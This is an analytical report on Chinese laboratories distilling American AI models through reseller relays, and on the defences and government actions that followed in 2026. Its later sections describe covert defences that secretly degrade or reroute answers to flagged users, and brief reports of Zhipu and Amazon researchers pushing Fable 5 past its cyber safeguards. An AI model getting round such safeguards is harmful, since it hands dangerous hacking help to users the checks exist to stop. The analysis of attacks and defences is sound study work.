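Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so most of this traffic went through transfer stations, which are relays run by resellers. The resellers open accounts with American developers under false identities, often using stolen payment cards or API keys, and sell access to people the developers would turn away. They open new accounts when developers close existing ones. The requests seem to come from thousands of unrelated customers in permitted countries. One network ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other customers' traffic.

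Most people who pay a reseller for Claude presumably want to use it themselves, and SCSP notes that a relay's presence doesn't prove that its customers are distilling anything. But the reseller can save every conversation and sell the transcripts. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought such transcripts from data vendors, according to Anthropic. MiniMax set up its own relay behind a shell company, offering American models but none of MiniMax's. A laboratory can therefore get a rival model's answers without sending any questions itself, and Anthropic's counts may omit much of this trade.

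Moonshot also used Claude in a way that required no training. Anthropic says that Moonshot silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, including almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Moonshot also saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same with some programmers' requests.

This had a downside for China. One customer, who Anthropic believes was probably connected with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military buildings. The customer thought the data was going to a Chinese model, but it went to Anthropic, an American company, which described it in a public report.

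### How much text, and at what price

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a student model could learn from them. To convert exchanges into tokens, suppose each answer, including any reasoning, is 5,000 tokens long. This is reasonable for worked solutions, since DeepSeek's fine-tuning examples for R1 averaged about 5,400 tokens.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a project that publishes its models' training data as well as their weights, is a useful comparison for a pretraining corpus. It reports training on 22 trillion tokens.

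The table's price of $25 per million output tokens is also a guess. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives Kimi K3's price as $15, and *Kimi K3 vs Fable 5* (Bartak, 2026) puts this 70% below Fable 5's price, which would make Fable 5 about $50. Most of the campaigns targeted Claude Opus, the tier below Fable, so the table uses half that price.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Tokens of answers | Share of a 22-trillion-token corpus | Bill for the answers |
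|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, disclosed in February | 150,000 | 0.75 billion | 0.003% | $19,000 |
| Moonshot, disclosed in February | 3.4 million | 17 billion | 0.08% | $425,000 |
| MiniMax, disclosed in February | 13 million | 65 billion | 0.3% | $1.6 million |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 144 billion | 0.7% | $3.6 million |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 755 billion | 3.4% | $19 million |
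| Moonshot, May to July | 23 million | 115 billion | 0.5% | $2.9 million |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 61 billion | 0.3% | $1.5 million |

The token counts could easily be too high. When Claude works as a programming agent, one exchange may be a single step in a long job, and Claude's answer may be only a few hundred tokens long. If answers averaged 1,000 tokens, the figures in the last three columns would be a fifth as large.

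The estimated bill could be too low, because an agent's requests often include a lot of code. If input costs a fifth as much per token as output, as it does for Kimi K3, then 20,000 tokens of code add 10 cents to an answer that costs 12.5 cents. The estimate could also be too high, because people who use stolen cards don't pay the list price themselves.

Even allowing for these errors, the answers are far too few to replace pretraining but more than enough for fine-tuning. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 4.3 billion tokens. Moonshot's total for May to July is about 27 times that amount. DeepSeek's February total is about a sixth of it, so that campaign may have been little more than an experiment.

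The campaigns were also cheap. Wildeford and Bearman cite data from Epoch AI suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. Three months of Claude's answers would have cost Alibaba about a thousandth of that.

### Kimi K3 and the White House's accusation

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion weights, which the company promised to publish by 27 July. Moonshot conceded in its launch post on the Kimi website that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that K3 generally beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on Moonshot's own benchmarks.

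Tests by others gave broadly similar results. K3 ranked second to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, a test of agents' office work, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. It scored 5 points below Fable 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which corresponds to a lag of a little over four months.

Moonshot credits its own engineering for K3's performance. K3 has new ways of carrying information through long texts and between its layers. For each token, it uses only 16 of its 896 "experts", or specialised sub-networks. The company says these changes, along with better data and training methods, make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning compute into capability.

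On 22 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, gave a different explanation in a post on X. He wrote that Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models and had used it on Fable (Quartz, 2026). He also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American companies may not sell to Chinese firms, and of using more of these chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Kratsios had already accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation in an April memo (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

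The two accusations are partly competing explanations for K3's performance. If Moonshot trained K3 on some of the best chips in the world, the chips account for some of that performance, which leaves less to attribute to distillation.

The best-known reply came from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes his post: "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." He was counting from 1 July, when Fable became available, to K3's launch. Several AI researchers also complained that the officials had shown no evidence. According to a summary in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and also argued that distillation is common in both countries.

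### Was there enough time?

Xian left out the three days in June when Fable 5 was first available. Anthropic released the model on 9 June, withdrew it on 12 June under a government order, and restored it on 1 July. Moonshot could therefore have queried Fable for about three days in June and 15 in July before K3's launch.

Moonshot can't have pretrained a 2.8-trillion-weight model on Fable's answers in that time, so K3 must have been well under way when Fable first appeared. Moonshot's launch post says an early version of K3 did most of the team's work optimising chip code late in development.

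Moonshot could, however, have used Claude's answers for fine-tuning. According to Anthropic, Moonshot sent Claude about 250,000 requests a day from May to July. Three days at that rate would give 750,000 answers, almost as many as the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. Moonshot would then have had more than a month to use them.

The computing would fit in the time available too. All of R1's training after its base model took 147,000 chip hours, or three days on a cluster of 2,048 chips. K3 is over four times R1's size, but if nearly all its weights are in the experts, it uses only about 50 billion of them for each token, plus any shared parts, compared with 37 billion for R1. The same amount of fine-tuning therefore shouldn't take many times longer.

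So Xian's joke is a reply to the claim that K3 was built from Fable, but not to the claim that Moonshot used Fable's answers to improve K3 at the end. It's less clear whether Moonshot did this. Anthropic was in the best position to know, and in September it said Moonshot's traffic had gone overwhelmingly to Opus. It didn't mention K3. The only attempts on Fable that it described in detail came from Zhipu, the maker of the GLM models, which is known abroad as Z.ai. Zhipu wanted Fable's hacking skills, ran into its safeguards and gave up. American intelligence agencies may have evidence that Anthropic lacks or didn't publish.

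K3's writing offers an independent clue to how it was trained. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether frontier models could tell which company's AI had written stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts by Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models, but the models being tested usually mistook K3's writing for Claude's. It would be surprising if Moonshot had trained K3 without a good deal of text by Claude.

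The resemblance doesn't show how much of K3's ability came from Claude. Style is the easiest thing for a student model to learn, as the Berkeley experiments with ChatGPT's answers showed. Desai and colleagues found that the models usually identified Alibaba's Qwen3.8 as GPT, although Anthropic accuses Alibaba of the largest campaign against Claude. Resemblance is evidently a poor measure of how many answers a company collected.

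K3 beat Opus 4.8 on most of Moonshot's tests. If most of the answers came from Opus, that is also hard to explain by imitation alone, so Moonshot probably added something of its own.

### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models. They said distillation is the "critical core" of these firms' model development and that the Chinese government probably knows about it. They also listed the American models each firm had used and advised American companies on countermeasures.

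The list for DeepSeek has a problem with dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek used 12 models to train R1 and V3 "between late 2024 and mid-2025", and they describe R1 as released in early 2025. Most of the 12 did not exist then. DeepSeek did publish later versions of both models, so it is worth checking whether these fit better:

| DeepSeek model | Released | Teachers on the list that had come out since the previous row |
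|---|---|---|
| R1 | January 2025 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| V3-0324 | March 2025 | Claude 3.7 |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The other two names, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", probably refer to small versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

If "V3" includes later versions up to V3.2, DeepSeek could have used every model on the list. But then the period is wrong, because GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. No version of R1 can have learned from those three models or from Grok 4, since the last R1 dates from May.

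MiniMax's entry has a similar flaw. The agencies list Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, as a source for MiniMax's M2, which came out in October. The dates would again fit if the agencies meant a later version of M2.

These may be careless summaries of good evidence. My best guess is that somebody listed every American model that a company's accounts queried, then attached the list to the company's best-known products. Either way, the list doesn't show which answers went into which models. Moonshot's entry even includes gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download for free.

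DeepSeek's list does not include o1. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available for the original R1, and neither is a reasoning model. DeepSeek could have used them to polish R1's writing, but not to teach it to reason like o1.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it leaves out "the true cost of the data". The figure does leave out a great deal, but the price of the answers is a minor part of what is missing. Buying all 4.3 billion tokens of R1's fine-tuning examples at $25 per million would have cost DeepSeek about $108,000, adding 2% to the figure. The agencies may mean what American companies spent to make the answers possible, which is a fair complaint about free-riding but isn't a cost to DeepSeek.

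Their argument for the "critical core", that the campaigns were so large and sophisticated, is weak given the prices above. Moonshot might spend $3 million on answers whether it expected them to transform K3 or to improve it slightly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks that K3 did learn from Claude, also writes in *On Kimi K3* (2026) that Moonshot would do this even if it helped only a little.

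### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

An American official told Reuters in November that distillation was the main reason the gap between American and Chinese AI had narrowed. According to AsiaOne, the official was describing Washington's view in talks with Chinese regulators. Anthropic made a slightly weaker claim in February, writing that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

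People who know the Chinese companies' work also credit their engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Nathan Lambert, who covers open models on his site Interconnects, treats distillation as one factor among several. Fedasiuk thinks distillation helps Chinese laboratories begin developing reasoning in their models, but he points out that Moonshot developed its "swarms" of cooperating agents itself. He expects that ending the campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. Mowshowitz says distillation from Claude is clearly part of K3's story but "nothing close to the whole story".

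Wildeford and Bearman want sanctions on the companies involved, but they describe the size of the effect as unclear and disputed. Another model's answers can interact badly with the rest of a developer's training data, and the model trained on them doesn't always improve. They also worry that Americans could overestimate China if they mistake borrowed ability for homegrown ability, much as they overestimated the Soviet Union's missiles during the Cold War.

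Most of the accusers have something to gain. Anthropic competes with K3 for customers, and it supports export controls on chips. In February it argued that people who don't see the distillation behind fast Chinese progress mistake that progress for proof that the controls don't work. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and Osmonbekov (2026) asked in Fortune whether the Alibaba dispute cast doubt on how well a frontier laboratory can defend its lead. A company in that position has little reason to advertise that rivals can copy its product for a few million dollars. Moonshot and Alibaba would rather take the credit for their models. Anthropic's counts of the requests deserve more trust than its opinion about their effect, because it can see the requests arrive but not what happens to the answers afterwards.

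The history of the gap gives some support to the sceptics. The American lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index fell from well over 20 points at the start of September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", so most of that narrowing came before the campaigns they describe. The lead then grew to 11 points by April 2026, while the campaigns were going on. It fell to 5 in July, after the busiest months of collection, which fits the officials' view better. But that drop came from a single model, which also had new chips and a new design if Kratsios and Moonshot are both telling the truth. Mowshowitz also notes that K3's preliminary score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, so there is no sudden jump to attribute to Fable's answers. Older distillation could still have contributed to the trend.

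K3's strengths and weaknesses are equally ambiguous evidence of whether it learned from Claude. The campaigns concentrated on programming and agents, and K3 does best in front-end code but lags far behind in the hardest mathematics. This is roughly what one would expect if K3 had learned its best skills from Claude, but one would also expect it from a company whose customers pay for code.

A controlled experiment that trained the same base model twice, with and without the American answers and with the same compute, would settle more than any of this evidence. DeepSeek's comparison of copying with reinforcement learning comes close, but it used a much smaller model and a teacher model from the same company. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. Moonshot could run the experiment on K3, but it has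 no reason to publish an unflattering result. An American laboratory could run a similar one on a published Chinese base model.

Outsiders could also learn from a successful block how much Chinese AI development depends on distillation. If distillation is at its core, new Chinese models should fall well below their trend within months of losing access to American models' answers. If it is one ingredient among several, new models should arrive somewhat later or score slightly lower, and the companies should mostly continue as before.

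## Defences against distillation and the Chinese delays of autumn 2026

Something close to such a block may have begun in the second half of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to copy, and in November Reuters reported that this had slowed two Chinese laboratories. Published experiments gave little reason to expect a large effect. In most of them the defence barely affects the student model, and the more effective defences either fail against a collector who makes some effort or have some downside for honest customers.

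### Spotting the collectors

A single request from a distillation campaign usually looks harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which any honest customer might send. A campaign becomes detectable when many accounts repeatedly send near-copies of the same prompt.

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to watch for new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage, and for single subscriptions with as much traffic as a whole company would produce. They report that Chinese laboratories save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

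Many detectors in the research literature monitor one account at a time and flag it when its questions don't look like a normal customer's. In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) point out that someone with hundreds of accounts can make each one look normal. The agencies therefore want model developers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare what they see, since a laboratory that splits its questions among five suppliers may look like a small customer to each.

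When collectors are rare, even a good detector can flag mostly honest customers. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a collector, and the detector flags 90% of those accounts and 1% of the honest ones. Out of a million accounts, it flags 900 collectors and 9,990 honest customers, so 92% of the flagged accounts are innocent. To cut that share to 10%, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than one honest account in 10,000.

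### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI shows customers only a summary of its models' reasoning, and Anthropic has done the same since Claude 4, according to the ETH Zurich study *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026).

Jiang's DistillGuard, the study in which removing the working cut the student's mathematics score to 31.4%, tested nine versions of such defences. The teacher was an Alibaba model with 14 billion weights, and the student was an older Alibaba model with 7 billion. The student learned from the same 10,000 answers each time, after one defence had altered them. The tests were 500 competition mathematics problems, 164 short programming tasks, and 80 conversations that another model graded from 1 to 10. Jiang also tested the teacher's answers after each alteration, to estimate what an honest customer would lose. Five of the ten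 conditions show the pattern:

| Defence | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | Student, conversation | Teacher, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 72.2% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of questions | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60.0% |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 68.2% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |

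Removing the working was the only defence that made a large difference, and it did so only in mathematics. Jiang suggests that code is different because a finished program already contains the reasoning behind it. The weak effect on code is bad news for American developers, since the Chinese campaigns mostly targeted programming. But the programming tasks in the test were short, and the student scored at least 89% on them with or without a defence, so the result is a poor guide to long jobs for AI agents.

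Deleting the working from a finished solution shouldn't change the final answer, yet the teacher's score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, which looks like a severe loss for honest customers. The deletion probably lost or garbled many of the answers as well. If so, the student learned from damaged answers, and its score of 31.4% exaggerates how much hiding the working hinders distillation. A company that lets its model reason in private and shows only the result doesn't lose accuracy in this way, but its customers can't check how the model got there.

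DistillGuard may also understate how well the other defences work. Jiang compares each student trained on defended answers with one trained on unaltered answers, not with the student before distillation. The student was already a capable model, and if the unaltered answers improved it only slightly, even a good defence would make little difference.

### Marking the answers

A developer can also mark its answers by slightly favouring certain words according to a secret rule. Readers don't notice the pattern, but a statistical test finds it. Diao and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Sander and colleagues that such marks are "radioactive", meaning that a student model trained on marked text picks up the same preferences, which the test can detect even if only a small part of the training text was marked.

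Marking a model's answers doesn't prevent distillation, but it could settle arguments about whether it happened. If Anthropic had marked Claude Fable 5's answers, it could test Kimi K3 for the mark. Finding it would be much better evidence than K3's Claude-like prose. A court or a sanctions office could use such a result, though the student model would already exist by then. Most marking schemes also change the wording that honest customers get, if only slightly.

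### Altering answers for suspected collectors

The agencies' September advisory recommends a more aggressive defence, in which American companies "subtly alter" their answers to suspected collectors so that the campaigns yield less. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, reports that companies are to do this only when highly confident that a request is malicious, and without telling the user.

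Anthropic had already tried something similar. Libon and colleagues describe two defences in the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which leaked in March 2026. One secretly added descriptions of made-up tools to the instructions in some sessions, presumably so that a student model trained on the transcripts would try to use those tools. The other replaced the model's reasoning between steps with a summary.

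The argument for secrecy is that a collector who loses an account notices and opens another, but will keep paying for spoiled answers without knowing they are spoiled. The campaigns were cheap, so the wasted money is a minor loss. A failed training run, or the staff time needed to check every batch of answers, would set the collector back more.

Jiang's results show that simply wrong answers do surprisingly little damage to a model trained on them. A collector can also use a program to check answers in mathematics and code and discard the wrong ones. Researchers have therefore looked for answers that are correct but make poor training data.

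The best-known method is antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues published in 2025. A small model standing in for the student estimates which next words would most harm a model trained on them, and the teacher model outputs those words more often. Savani and colleagues found that the student's accuracy fell by about 40% when the teacher's fell by 20%. They assumed that the collector asks each question once and trains on the answers without filtering them.

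Libon and colleagues repeated the original test with the same models and 5,231 grade-school mathematics problems, changing only the assumptions about the collector. They describe a collector by how many queries he can make, how many different questions he has, and what the API lets him send and see. Basic tidying of the answers before training recovered much of the student's lost accuracy without extra queries. The student did almost as well as if there had been no defence at the three weakest of the five settings tested when the collector made twice as many queries as he had questions. The defence did almost nothing at any of the five settings when he made still more queries and used an input feature that some APIs offer but Anthropic has removed from its newer models.

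The argument about the number of queries applies to other defences too. If a defence makes the teacher wrong more often, honest customers have to ask again when they get a bad answer, and the company can hardly stop collectors from making just as many queries. The study covers one defence, one small student and one easy kind of mathematics, so it doesn't show that every such defence fails. It does show that a figure like "40%" means little unless the collector in the test behaves like a real one.

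*Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) proposes changing the teacher model's style instead. Earlier research had found that much of what a student model gains from reasoning traces comes from copying their style, so it should learn less from traces written in a bad style. When a detector flags a user, the teacher switches among four unhelpful styles. It writes in clipped notes, wanders off to an unrelated subject before returning to the problem, starts with a wrong method and then abandons it, or uses dense jargon. One jargon-filled answer to a school arithmetic problem included the phrase "the magnitude of pecuniary remittance".

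The researchers did not need to retrain the model. They had it solve 200 problems normally and again in each style, and recorded its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers at each layer. The average difference between the two versions gives a direction, v, for that style. While the model answers a flagged user, the program changes the activity x at chosen layers to

x + α‖x‖v

where v has length 1 and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The strength α was between 0.03 and 0.1, so the push is 3 to 10% of the size of the activity it changes.

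Ngo and Chattopadhyay used a Google model with 12 billion weights as the teacher and tested four student models on mathematics. Students trained on the altered answers were about 6 to 12% less accurate than those trained on normal ones. The teacher still usually reached the right answer. In one timing test, it took 18% longer with this method and about 260% longer with antidistillation sampling. Customers the detector doesn't flag get normal answers.

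The defence has two serious weaknesses. Having a capable model rewrite the answers in a plain style made them easy to learn from again. The defence also needs a very good detector, because students did about as well with half of the answers altered as with none altered, and the damage became pronounced only at 75%. This need conflicts with the agencies' advice to act only when highly confident, since a cautious company will give many collectors unaltered answers that students can learn from.

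### Making many accounts worth one

Diao and colleagues, who work at Peking University, Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon, propose a defence that needs no detector. A language model picks each word using its probabilities and a series of random numbers, and a starting number called the seed determines the whole series. Normally every answer gets a new seed. Under this defence, the company groups questions by meaning and sets the seed from the group and the number of questions the account has already asked in it.

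A customer with one account never gets the same seed twice, so the answers are as good and as varied as before. But every account's first question about fractions gets the same seed. A collector who sent the earlier example, "The patient has a high", from 100 accounts would normally get "fever", "temperature" and "pulse" in roughly the teacher's proportions, and the student could learn those proportions. Under this defence, all 100 accounts get the same word.

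In the simplest version, without separate questions, K accounts that each collect T answers give the student KT independent examples. The gap between the student's error on those examples and its error on new ones shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT). If every account gets the same T answers, the gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T, so it is √K times as large, or about seven times as large for 50 accounts.

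For the main experiment, an Alibaba model with 397 billion weights answered ten versions of each question. The researchers assumed that the company's grouping was imperfect, so questions in the same group shared a seed only 70% of the time. They tested school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and programming (HumanEval):

| Test | Student | Before training | Normal answers | Linked answers | Share of the gain lost |
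|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 36% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math, 7 billion | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 26% |
| MATH | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 39% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math, 7 billion | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 19% |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 44% |

The student models lost between a fifth and slightly under half of what they would have gained, which is a good result for a defence that leaves the quality of each customer's answers unchanged. However, two customers who ask the same question may get the same text, and Diao and colleagues note that academics who run large tests from many accounts would need separate access.

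The experiment favours the defence, because the collector asks every question in ten versions. The method is much less effective against someone who asks a wide range of questions, since few of them fall into the same group. Linked seeds would hardly affect the transcripts that laboratories buy from the resellers behind transfer stations, because those transcripts contain whatever thousands of real customers happened to ask.

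All four studies trained small language models to imitate answers directly. These models had three to eight billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. In Ngo and Chattopadhyay's study, the strongest student lost only 6 to 7%, which suggests that a frontier laboratory's models would lose less than these small ones. None of the studies tested using a model to grade other answers, as DeepSeek used Claude. Altering grades might work much better, because a slightly wrong grade for an essay is hard to notice, and the student's reinforcement learning would then reward the wrong things.

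### The backlash over Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with hidden restrictions, and honest users complained. Automatic classifiers checked each request for signs of distillation, frontier model development, or dangerous work in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and passed suspicious requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 curbs*, writes that Anthropic meant to keep Chinese laboratories out, but that the loudest complaints came from Western AI researchers.

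Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Anthropic wrote in its documentation that its limits on frontier model development would "not be visible to the user". Someone studying how models learn could therefore get worse answers without knowing why, and might blame the model or their own experiment. Within about two days, Anthropic changed how it enforced the limits but kept them in place.

Three months later the security agencies recommended the same kind of secrecy, though only for suspected distillation. An honest customer who loses an account can complain and perhaps get it back, but one who is secretly given worse answers won't know to complain. If the detector is as good as the one in the example above, most of the customers given worse answers are innocent. Companies would do better to block accounts openly when they have doubts, and alter answers only for collectors whom several companies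 have identified independently.

It's unclear how well Fable's restrictions worked. The agencies write that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable data to train K3. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) mentions only one case of misuse that involved a model of Fable's class, though Fable came out in June, late in the period the report covers (December 2025 to August 2026). Both accounts could be true if Moonshot sent requests to Fable and the classifiers passed them to Opus, because the agencies may have counted the requests by the model Moonshot asked for, and Anthropic by the model that answered.

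### What happened to GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), a Reuters story, reported on 26 November that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship, GLM-5.5. Two people said Z.ai had planned to release it in November, and one of them said "increasingly effective" safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay. According to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards had also slowed that company's work, and that it had started distilling Google's and Meta's latest models instead.

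The events of autumn 2026 are the closest thing so far to a natural experiment, in which outside events change a laboratory's access to rival models and people can observe the effect on its own. Unfortunately, at nearly the same time, on 19 November, a new American rule began to limit how much computing power Chinese companies can rent in data centres abroad.

The dates help to separate the two causes. Z.ai had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, and one of Reuters' sources said the compute rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule came too late in November to explain much of the first delay, so the safeguards, other problems or both must account for most of it. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion weights, four times as many as the model behind Z.ai's current flagship, and a training run of a new size can easily be late for ordinary reasons.

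So the safeguards probably delayed Z.ai by a month or two at most. At the frontier's recent pace on the Epoch Capabilities Index, that delay amounts to one or two points, compared with Kimi K3's 5-point gap at release.

The threat to Moonshot from the compute rule is larger. The company usually releases a major model every six months, and it expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely. Six extra months are worth about 7 points. This is a worst-case forecast, however, and Kimi K4 can't yet be late, because K3 came out in July and K4 wasn't due until January. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to K3, which makes the forecast more believable. These details all come from unnamed insiders, who may prefer to blame Washington for a delay rather than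 their own engineers.

Z.ai also released a new model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, while the safeguards were supposedly holding the company back. It builds on an existing model with 750 billion weights, and Z.ai says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is even roughly true, the company can still make progress through its own engineering, but this doesn't prove that it can do without American answers. The agencies say that by the middle of 2026 Z.ai had already collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, which it can still use however good the safeguards become. Saved answers lose their value only gradually, as the frontier moves on, so the full effect of a block would take months to appear.

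The next few releases should be more informative about the cause of the delays, because the compute rule affects Moonshot more than Z.ai. Moonshot trains its models on rented chips abroad and is now looking for more capacity in Europe. Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. Both face the same safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic. If Moonshot falls much further behind its usual schedule than Z.ai does, the compute rule is the more likely cause. If both fall behind by about the same amount, the safeguards probably explain more of the delay.

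Moonshot's move to Google and Meta suggests that the safeguards made OpenAI's and Anthropic's models less useful to it, since it would otherwise have had little reason to switch. But Moonshot can still train on answers from American models. Chinese laboratories will lose access to such answers only if every American company with a good enough model protects it about as well as OpenAI and Anthropic protect theirs.

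## The June 2026 order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models

The safeguards that slowed Z.ai and Moonshot made American models harder to copy while letting companies keep selling them. A company can also decline to offer a model to most of the world, and its government can order it to withdraw one. Both happened to Anthropic's strongest models in 2026. China had no official access to lose, so the order mainly affected Americans and people in friendly countries. Their experience shows the risk a country takes when it relies on a foreign model, even with the owner's permission.

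### Who could use Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws in software and writing programs to exploit them that the company invited only selected organisations to use it, to find and fix flaws in their own code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners, and over 40 other organisations also got access. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

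Most of the early partners were American, but heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that the British government's AI Security Institute could also test the model. British banks still lacked access six weeks after Mythos first caused concern. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said at the time that Anthropic was willing to let them try it but that the matter had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the US administration" (iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*).

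The European Union waited longer for access to Mythos. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank asked for it because the model had found flaws in software that European banks use, and no European institution could see the findings. The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* reports that European Commission officials met Anthropic four or five times and flew to San Francisco to argue for access. Around the end of May, Anthropic offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but the two sides still had to agree on terms.

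A representative of a Chinese think tank also pressed Anthropic's staff for access to Mythos at a closed-door meeting in Singapore that spring, but they refused. American officials told the New York Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, according to TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats the Financial Times' list of countries, which includes Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. One of the new members was SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier. Within days the White House asked Anthropic to remove it because of alleged ties to China, and Anthropic immediately did. SK Telecom denies the ties.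 This account of SK Telecom's removal comes from a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*.

So before any formal order existed, the American government could already get a company in an allied country removed from the programme by asking.

### The order and its reversal

Anthropic launched two new models on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that block most hacking requests. Anthropic expected these safeguards to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted, and only a small number of the selected partners received it.

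Two days later Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told senior officials that the company's researchers had got Fable to provide information about cyberattacks that it should have withheld. The Fortune article *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes several calls the next day between the administration and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei argued that the researchers had found a narrow gap in the safeguards. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told Amodei that he was making a bad decision.

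At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required the company to obtain "an individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere, according to the Bloomberg story that News Times (2026) reprinted. A "foreign person" is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or any organisation incorporated elsewhere, so the term included some of Anthropic's own employees in California.

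Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality as they logged in, so that evening it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. It left its older models running. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company called the order a misunderstanding and objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow bypass.

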